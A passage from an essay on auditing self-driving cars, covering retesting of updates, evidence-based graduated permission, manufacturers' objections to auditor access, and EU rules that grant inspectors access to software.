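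Updates made in good faith also need retesting. If an update made a car fail 1 per cent of the scenarios it used to pass, rerunning 300 of those scenarios, chosen at random, would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one failure. In simulation, this would hardly delay an urgent repair, but it would miss faults in situations that the scenario library left out.

In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) propose replacing one-off approval with permission that grows or shrinks with the evidence. A regulator might first allow a delivery drone to fly only in the countryside by day, then add towns or night flights if it performed well, and withdraw permission if its performance declined. A robotaxi company could similarly release each update in one district before the rest of the city. Checkers would then need permanent access to the company's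 logs, rather than access for a single test.

### What makers object to

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, name trade secrets, security and privacy, and cost as three interests that limit auditors' access. A trained driving system and its data may be a company's most valuable property, and a checker who leaves for a rival could take some of that knowledge along. Security risks also grow with access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data from AI models, and copied some of their abilities, using only ordinary queries. Driving logs contain pictures of passers-by who never agreed to appear in them. Explaining a complex system to outsiders also takes time from the engineers who maintain it.

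Competition strengthens these objections. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) links the growing use of black-box methods to companies becoming more secretive to protect their lead. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues for publishing data from automated vehicles, predicts that manufacturers would challenge any requirement to share it, as they have challenged other disclosure rules.

Secrecy did not protect Bosch's engine software very well, since hobbyists were already trading the code and design documents. But those files were of little use without the engine, whereas a rival could use a stolen driving network in its own cars. It would be safer for checkers to examine the network at the maker's offices, as EU officials can already do with confidential safety analyses. The maker would then control the computers, however, and could see what the checkers were looking for. Checkers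 could reduce that risk by bringing their own test cases and comparing the hash of the network they examine with the hash of the network in a car in service.

*Access Denied* (2025) proposes making companies justify any limit on an auditor's access, and commercial interest alone would not be a sufficient reason. It cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give their auditors all the relevant data and to publish the audit results. The Act protects privacy when the results are published, without restricting what the auditors may see.

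European type-approval law (EU, 2018) already gives approval authorities and test houses a similar right. They can see whatever software and algorithms "they consider to be necessary" for their work, and can demand documents on how the maker developed them. They must decide what is necessary, so the right is of little use to an authority without staff who can read the code or know when to ask for it.

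A regulator could reduce the burden on makers by requiring access to code only when other evidence justifies it. Checkers would routinely have the car and its logs, and they could inspect the code if they found a gap between track and road performance that the maker could not explain. California regulators knew of such a gap in the spring of 2014 and spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain it.
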